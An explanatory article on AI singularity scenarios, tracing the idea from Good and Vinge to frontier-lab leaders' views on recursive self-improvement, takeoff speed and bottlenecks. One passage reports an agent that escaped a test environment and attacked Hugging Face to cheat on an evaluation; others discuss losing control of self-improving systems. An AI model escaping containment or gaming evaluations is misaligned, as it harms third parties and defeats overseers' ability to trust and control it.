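# AI singularity scenarios: what frontier lab leaders think rapid self-improvement requires, and the evidence

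## What an AI singularity would be and what it would require

An AI singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world too fast for people to follow or foresee. Most accounts of how this could happen depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation helps to build a better one, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. For decades, mainly mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed the idea, but it is now part of the plans of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

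### From Good's argument to the word "singularity"

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

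Good's definition implies that machines could design better machines, but an intelligence explosion needs a further premise. If each improvement is smaller than the last, or takes longer to find, machines can go on improving their successors indefinitely while progress slows down. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Economists have since disputed Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In the models of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the process. In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts accepted the weaker claim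 that automating AI research could lead to an explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026).

The word "singularity" has a separate history. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought this might come through AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said it might never happen if computer hardware stopped improving because nobody managed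 to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which used exponential growth in computing to predict a singularity in 2045.

Chalmers noted that by 2010 "singularity" had become a common name for Good's intelligence explosion. That usage conflates machines improving machines with the limit of what people can foresee. Either could occur without the other. Steady progress could carry society past what anyone can predict, and a burst of progress confined to AI research could leave most of daily life unchanged.

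### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In an early dispute, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else or whether gains would spread through the economy as they occurred. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists this test alongside some thirty other definitions.

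Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be much faster than recent growth. Robin Hanson estimated in 2008 that the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years. The four-year doubling in Christiano's scenario means growth of about 19% a year, just below the 20% threshold that the economist William Nordhaus set for an economic singularity. Similarly, lab leaders such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has written that takeoff has already started, may expect it to be gradual, but it could still be the fastest economic change on record.

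### How a laboratory builds a model, and where the loop closes

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Laboratories set those numbers in stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, they give it tasks and adjust the numbers using feedback on its answers. Running the finished model is called inference.

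These stages don't separate the work people do well, because a task such as writing code for experiments is part of all of them. The research group Epoch AI therefore sorted more than sixty tasks by their place in the research cycle. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has six categories, which the technology site Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

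A hypothetical example shows how these steps fit together. A team suspects that a different mix of training text would make its model better at mathematics. Someone has to *decide* to give the idea staff and chips ahead of competing ideas. The team *designs* a small experiment and settles what result would count as success. It *builds* the code, datasets and tests the experiment needs. It *runs* the training on a cluster of chips, watching for faults and restarting the job when it fails. The team then *analyses* whether the gain is real and likely to hold in a larger model, and *communicates* the results to colleagues, who use them in the next round of decisions. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed said that hypotheses come quickly and implementation is time-consuming, though a project needs both.

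In the loop behind an intelligence explosion, once a model produced by this cycle is good enough, the laboratory uses it for the same six kinds of task, and a better model makes the next cycle faster or more productive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so this description has support inside two of the leading laboratories.

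At present the loop is much stronger in the taxonomy's building and running phases than in its deciding phase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them in choosing goals. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 4 the AI does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic used almost the same words in September 2026 when it said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, a figure ABC News reported.

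### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the term for three different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, attributes much of the confusion in the debate to these different uses.

In the loosest sense, the term means any use of AI that helps advance AI research. METR lists Elon Musk, who heads xAI, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who use it this way. By this definition, the process began years ago. The computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

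A stricter definition requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Something that doubles every twelve months grows exponentially. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 48 months (12 ÷ (1 − 0.75)). This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a quantity that reaches infinity in finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this. Physical limits would stop any real process from completing the series. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more practically, to mean years of progress compressed into months.

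Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement in the strictest sense, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark has called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds.

Autonomy and acceleration do not imply each other. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow, if ideas were running out faster than the workforce grew. Progress could also accelerate sharply while people still chose the research directions. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues drop the term RSI from their analysis and study "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

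The ambiguity of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) explains some of the apparent disagreement between laboratories. In mid-2026 OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems, while Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet." But the two companies had described very similar workplaces. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in April that AI wrote about the same share of his company's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article from that summer. OpenAI meant that feedback had begun and Anthropic meant that autonomy had not been reached, so the statements can both be true. The remaining dispute is over how far the present feedback is from autonomy or from self-sustaining acceleration, and arguments over whether RSI "has begun" do little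 to settle it.

### The software route and the hardware route

AI can speed up its own development by improving software or hardware. Chan and colleagues use "software" to mean the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into a model, including techniques for training or running it on fewer chips. Improving hardware means making better chips and more of them. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from software advances alone, with the stock of chips held roughly constant.

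The software route could be quicker because a laboratory can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists, while a better chip design must first go through years of manufacturing and construction. AI is also improving rapidly at the kind of work involved in software research.

A fixed stock of chips could still run a very large number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of some 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that have expert ability and need no more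 computing power to run than today's. It also doesn't measure how many useful ideas those researchers would have, or how long they would wait for chips to test them.

Hardware feedback is slower but could lift some of those limits. AI already assists in chip design, and robots might one day automate chip factories. There is also a financial loop, in which more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this is already happening within single firms, though they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the research loop.

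### What would have to hold first

Good asked for one thing, a machine good enough at designing machines. The present debate has added a good many more conditions. The technical ones concern models, chips and data:

- AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing which problems are worth pursuing and which results to trust.
- Tasks that resist automation do not hold up all the rest.
- Growth in the research workforce outruns diminishing returns.
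- Computing power suffices for experiments as well as for the AI researchers themselves.
- New data, or tasks with automatically checkable answers, replace the dwindling supply of internet text.
- Slow steps, above all training runs of three months or more, become shorter or avoidable.
- Skill at AI research carries over to other fields; otherwise the acceleration stays narrow.

The institutional ones concern firms, rules and governments:

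- Laboratories let AI systems take research decisions, and human review does not become the new limit on speed.
- Investors go on financing chips, power and staff ahead of revenue.
- Developers can keep control of systems that people no longer build step by step.
- Governments and voters allow the process to go ahead.
- Rival laboratories do not agree on a verified pause, which Anthropic says it would expect to join.

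Most of these are claims about what an explosion would need to happen, but laboratory leaders present human control and public consent as conditions that ought to hold. According to ABC News, OpenAI has said that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". An explosion could still happen at a laboratory that ignored both conditions, unless a government or a rival intervened.

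As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so feedback in the loosest sense is already happening. No frontier laboratory has reported a model that designed and trained its own successor without people. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

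## The view that takeoff has begun and will be gradual

AI already helps build better AI at the leading laboratories. Several laboratory heads say that takeoff has started or that the singularity is here, and they expect rapid but continuous progress. Sam Altman, who has written about gradual takeoff since 2023, told the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

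### Starting early in order to go slowly

At first Altman presented gradual takeoff mainly as a goal. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. In it, Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI would give people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation. He also argued that releasing weaker systems first would let developers learn from mistakes instead of having only one chance "to get it right".

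He also wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow, and that an early arrival would favour a slow takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a new AI method could exploit at once. Suppose that the computing power a laboratory can buy triples every year. A laboratory that trains a bigger model each year triples the computing power it uses at each step and can study the result before the next one. If every laboratory stopped for five years while the available computing power kept tripling, the first to resume could make a 243-fold (3⁵) increase in a single step.

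*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out several conditions that the argument depends on. The overhang must be smaller now than it will be later. A breakthrough in computing technology, a sudden inflow of capital or a moratorium on large training runs could each enlarge it. The strategy also gives up time before takeoff to gain time during it, so the time gained must be worth more than the time lost. Even then, the conclusion fails if extra years of preparation would improve safety more than a slower takeoff would.

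Altman's later statements weaken the case. He now says that AI revenue pays for data centres. If so, a delay to AI would also delay much of the hardware that is supposed to accumulate. In September 2025 he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. Customers would use those chips, but a laboratory could switch many of them to research as soon as it had a model worth running. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run millions of AI researchers, which would use chips of this kind, so a large overhang may already exist.

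In the 2023 plan, Altman expected the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly, and thought that laboratories might have to slow down together at critical moments. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the plan to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

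### Altman's three loops

In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in a blog post called *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can return.) His argument relied on three feedback loops, which were at very different stages of development.

The first involves research. Scientists were telling him that AI made them two or three times more productive, and he thought the most significant use of that productivity was to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that it was not an AI system rewriting its own code without help. He wrote that if AI allowed a decade's research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

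A more literal form of self-improvement already existed on a small scale. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) described the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. It started with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and test software. The agent took a benchmark test, read the logs of its performance and proposed one change to its own code. The researchers tested the new version, kept it in an archive if it worked at all, and repeated the process from any version in the archive. After 80 generations, the score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements still worked when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so the agent had been improving the software around the model. The process did not include training a better model, which is much more expensive.

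In Altman's second, financial loop, revenue from AI pays for more data centres. The third loop is physical and was still conjecture in 2025. People might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as data-centre production became automated.

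An earlier post, *Three Observations* (February 2025), helps explain why he expects these loops to produce smooth progress. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore raises intelligence by the same amount, and exponential growth in spending yields steady gains. He added that the social and economic value of those gains grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for investment to stop growing in the near future.

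### Why each step should feel ordinary

Altman expects people to get used to each advance before the next one comes. He wrote that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then very soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel, and that they go from being amazed by a small computer program to wondering when AI will create a whole company. He summarized the pattern as "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He also expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

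He also appeals to the shape of the curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Exponential growth does have this property. Something that doubles every year will add as much in the coming year as in its whole history so far, whether it is in its first year or its fiftieth. People living through such growth would therefore always see fast growth ahead and slow growth behind, and no particular moment would stand out.

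The change Altman calls gentle could still be fast. He imagined that the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonizing space the next. Kahn placed him in the "slowish" takeoff camp, which fairly describes how he thinks the change will begin and feel, but not how far he thinks it could go within a decade.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for setting out his thoughts, but objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". In an essay that OpenAI published in September 2026, its own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. His concern is compatible with smooth progress, which could still be too fast for institutions to respond to.

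### Musk and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk has been saying since January 2026 that the singularity has arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In the summer he repeated, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." His reason concerns what AI can do now, whereas Altman's loops concern how fast it improves. Superhuman ability doesn't establish rapid improvement, since a chess program can be superhuman for decades without speeding up anything. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also reject the picture of a "single ladder" that humans and machines both climb. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they note that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless" at others that any child can do.

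Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more modest claim in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025. He wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that this improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no example or measurement, so outsiders could not tell whether he meant AI-written code, automatic tuning of a model or something more ambitious. He expected the coming change to be partly a new era and partly a continuation of older trends, such as the long shift of workers out of farming.

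### Amodei's version: fast but bounded

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". He argues in more detail than Altman that takeoff will be bounded, and first did so in an October 2024 essay about what "powerful AI" could do for the world. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

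Such a country would not transform the world in seconds or days, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argued, because intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires. Economists use the term "marginal return" for the extra output that comes from one more unit of an input while the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. The economist Benjamin Jones later opened a paper on AI with this passage. Amodei listed five things that can limit the return to intelligence:

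- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own rate, and hardware takes time to build. Many experiments must also follow one another, because each depends on the last.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that even enormous computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
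- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials, habits and the behaviour of governments all take time to change.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute limits. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of the others, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

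Amodei's main example is biology. He estimated, in what he called a guess, that powerful AI could make important discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He argued that much of biology's progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This evidence is suggestive, but the same researchers might also succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money, staff and equipment.

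Amodei's reason for not predicting a hundredfold acceleration is that some waiting is unavoidable. In a hypothetical case, a therapy needs five successive rounds of animal experiments lasting six months each, and researchers spend eighteen months on analysis and design between rounds. The project takes eight and a half years. If AI reduced the thinking time to nothing, the experiments would still take two and a half years. More intelligence could shorten the project further only by making some rounds unnecessary, but with enough AI, hundreds of such projects could run in parallel. This is why Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one.

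These limits apply most clearly to science outside AI. In a footnote, Amodei said that AI would probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because other factors would come to limit it. However, AI research is constrained by chips and training time rather than by cell growth or regulatory approval of trials, so we can infer little from biology about how much those constraints would slow it.

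By January 2026, Amodei was giving self-improvement a much larger role in his account. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities over a decade, but said that extending this trend probably underestimates the coming rate of progress. He wrote that the feedback loop had "already started" because AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. He thought the social consequences could take a few years longer.

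The following month, he estimated the loop's effect in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), telling Patel that coding models were giving Anthropic a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. At that rate, a year's work takes ten months or slightly more. He expected the figure to keep rising as Anthropic removed the steps that still slowed the process, and called the whole a "soft takeoff" of smooth but fairly steep exponentials. He expected the spread of AI through the economy to be a second exponential that lagged the first, because even an eager company has to pass security checks, find a budget and train its staff.

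Amodei thinks the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year as a result. Only the upper end of that range would double the economy in four years, as Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. At 10% a year, doubling would take about seven years. Amodei has also pointed out that the industry's computing power, now roughly tripling every year, cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

### Does a smooth past promise a smooth future?

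The best evidence for the gradual view is that AI has improved steadily through several changes of method, despite repeated predictions that it was about to stall. Such trends are also generally trustworthy because when many separate advances feed into a total, a surge in one and a delay in another tend to cancel out. Amodei made a related point while discussing human lifespan, remarking that a smooth trend in anything complex comes from adding up very different components.

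That reasoning fails if one cause speeds up all the components together, as automated research would. A model that is better at research could help with data, algorithms, chip use and testing in the same month. If AI was adding about 5% to Anthropic's speed in mid-2025, as Amodei estimates, nearly all of the smooth curve up to then came from human researchers and growing budgets. The curve is therefore weak evidence about what happens when AI does most of the work.

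Altman's logarithmic rule doesn't settle whether takeoff will be gradual either. If intelligence *I* equals *k* log *R*, where *R* stands for resources and *k* is a constant, and *R* grows at a steady rate *g*, then *I* rises at the steady rate *kg*. But the research, revenue and robot loops, which are his reasons for thinking that takeoff has begun, would all raise *g*. If they work as he hopes, intelligence will accelerate even if the logarithmic rule holds.

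Runaway growth can also be smooth. In faster-than-exponential growth, for example, each doubling takes less time than the last, but there need not be any jumps. If the first doubling took twelve months and the second nine, an observer at 21 months would have seen only those two. Because measurements of AI are rough, that could easily look like ordinary exponential growth with some noise. Since both kinds of growth can be smooth, researchers have to check whether the doubling times are shrinking to tell them apart.

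None of this shows that a sudden acceleration is coming. Bottlenecks could tighten as quickly as AI improves, which would keep progress on its earlier trend or below it. But smooth progress so far doesn't rule out an acceleration, and in 2023 OpenAI expected the last part of the takeoff to go quickly.

### Can "it has begun" be wrong?

Altman's claim is difficult to refute as he states it. He expects the transformation to start while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, so normal daily life is not evidence against him. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that, on this view, each new capability could be another sign that the transformation has arrived.

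Some critics answer with a stricter definition of the singularity. A few days before Altman's remark appeared, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson's criteria are a sensible test of whether people have lost control but a poor test of takeoff, since AI could accelerate research enormously while obeying every instruction.

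The individual loops are easier to check. If the research loop is strengthening, each researcher should get more done, and models should improve as a result. OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), although people still set the priorities and judged the results. This supports only the prediction that researchers get more done, because running more experiments does not necessarily mean making more progress. The financial loop would fail if revenue stopped paying for new data centres. The robot loop will have begun when robots do a substantial part of the work of making robots.

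An exchange with Patel suggests another test of Amodei's account. Patel asked why, if coding models make a laboratory so much more productive, the company with the best one doesn't pull ahead, and the leading laboratories instead keep changing places every few months. Amodei replied that the advantage had until recently been too small to matter, and that rivals were using Anthropic's models too. The first reason implies that the leader's margin should widen as the speed-up grows, but if it doesn't, Amodei could still cite the second.

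Patel was equally suspicious of appeals to slow adoption, which can explain away any missing effect on the economy. Amodei agreed that if a country of geniuses in a data centre existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. He said it plainly did not exist yet. He has also given dates for its arrival, so his forecast can be proved wrong, unlike the claim that "we are in the singularity".

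## The view that automating AI research could cause a sudden acceleration

People have done most of the research behind AI's steady progress so far. Several senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree with Amodei and Altman that AI is now making researchers gradually more productive, but they think the pace of progress could jump once AI does most of the research itself.

For a sudden acceleration, AI must be able to do nearly all the work of AI research, and research must then go much faster than it does when people do it. The labs have written mainly about whether AI can do the work. Chan and colleagues make the more detailed argument about speed.

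### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes three possible futures. In one, the exponential curves of recent years turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. This could happen if more data and computing power can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. Growth could also flatten if chip factories and power grids don't expand fast enough.

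Anthropic thinks a stall in AI progress is unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same rising curve. But an S-curve looks exponential until it begins to bend, which weakens this argument. The company also expects large changes even if models stop improving. For example, in the first weeks of a security effort called Project Glasswing, its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them became harder than finding them.

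In another scenario, gains compound as AI does most of the development work and people choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading this way. At Anthropic, Claude already writes code faster than people can review it, so review now holds up the work. Staff also have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue.

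The last possibility is full recursive self-improvement. The pace would then depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI found more efficient ways to use it. People would mostly oversee and check the work of a "virtual lab". Anthropic calls this plausible and expects that a system with these skills could also transform other sciences.

The safety of such a process is one of the things Anthropic is least certain about. Models might solve safety problems that people have not solved, or might decide to halt development. But small faults in today's models might also grow as each generation builds the next. Clark calculates that the accuracy of a 99.9% accurate safety technique would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500 if errors accumulated and nobody corrected them.

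Anthropic doesn't expect daily life to change at once even if self-improvement succeeds. A more intelligent AI would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and it couldn't bring forward an election whose date the constitution fixes.

### Why routine work might be enough

Favaro and Clark address the objection that choosing the right problems matters most and that people still do this. They reply that sudden insights are rare in AI, and that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic believes that AI can automate much of this work, and that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets the results.

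Anthropic's best evidence comes from tasks with a fixed goal. It asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These results show how quickly Claude has improved at this kind of work, but they don't show that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was.

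A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two people working for about a week recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

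The agents did less well at a task closer to building a successor. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent tries to improve a small open model's scores through further training. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reported that the best agents scored between 25% and 28% in April, compared with 51% for versions trained by human teams. He considered the agents' results "already quite meaningful" because the human teams included some of the field's best researchers. However, the models being trained were far smaller than frontier systems.

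Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People would spend their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, and each person could steer many more projects. Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which limits this acceleration because the parts of a process that have not sped up cap its overall speed.

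Suppose setting directions takes 5% of the work. If AI did the other 95% instantly, a project would still take one twentieth of the original time, so the greatest possible speed-up would be 20-fold. If AI did that 95% ten times faster, the speed-up would be just under sevenfold. In either case, research would then settle at a faster pace. For it to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over more of the remaining 5%, or people would have to get faster at it.

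Anthropic has some evidence that AI may learn to do this part too. Its researchers found 129 moments in past work sessions when a person had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. Claude was therefore becoming useful for noticing when researchers had taken an unproductive direction, but the tests don't show that it chose better than researchers in general.

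### Clark's forecast and Kaplan's decision

In May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He gave a 30% chance for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. He thought a demonstration with a smaller model would come within a year or two. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that would do the whole job alone after being told, "Make a better version of yourself".

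Clark based the forecast on his own judgement of public test results rather than a formal model. He believed that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but he was less sure about research. He concluded that AI research was mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity, so an uncreative system could improve itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

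Doubts about creativity were also why Clark did not expect full automation sooner. In one project he cited, mathematicians used a Gemini model on around 700 open problems and obtained 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. AI has since achieved more in mathematics, and by October *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) could cite AI's work on the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. This weakens one reason for his caution, although he had warned in May that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI.

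In his October speech, at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, Clark also said that the singularity had begun, meaning that AI was starting to speed up science and technology as a whole so much that people would struggle to keep up. His May forecast is about a more specific achievement, a model that can train its successor. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, he said he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

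Even if a model had this ability, a laboratory would still have to decide to use it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that people would probably face this decision between 2027 and 2030. He thought letting AI train itself could bring great benefits but could also be the moment people lost control. According to Axios, Anthropic proposed a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion in its May 2026 research agenda, to test how laboratory leaders, company boards and governments would make decisions.

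### OpenAI's targets and Pachocki's expectation

In October 2025, Altman set deadlines for OpenAI to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

By its own measurements, OpenAI has met the 2026 target. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under people's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still needed a good deal of direction. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

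Humans would still supervise the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028, so OpenAI could meet its target without Clark's forecast coming true. The researcher would work on deep learning, the method behind today's models, and on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. OpenAI said that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it should not necessarily pursue a rapid version.

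Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he had a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He based this on internal results he did not publish, so outsiders can't check the claim. He expects models in the next few years to bring advances at least as large as recent ones and to play a growing part in their own development.

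This amounts to a forecast that progress will continue at today's speed until AI can improve itself. Pachocki did not say how much faster it would go after that. Computing power is central in his account, because laboratories discover new algorithms largely while scaling up, and the important advances tend to come to those with the most computing power. If that remains true, automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips may find fewer improvements than one would expect from their number. However, he expects AI to improve the chips as well.

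OpenAI has already changed its research priorities in response. Pachocki wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics but had made this a lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent. He believes working towards self-improvement is the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. But he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole, and he called for slowdowns until laboratories have better safeguards.

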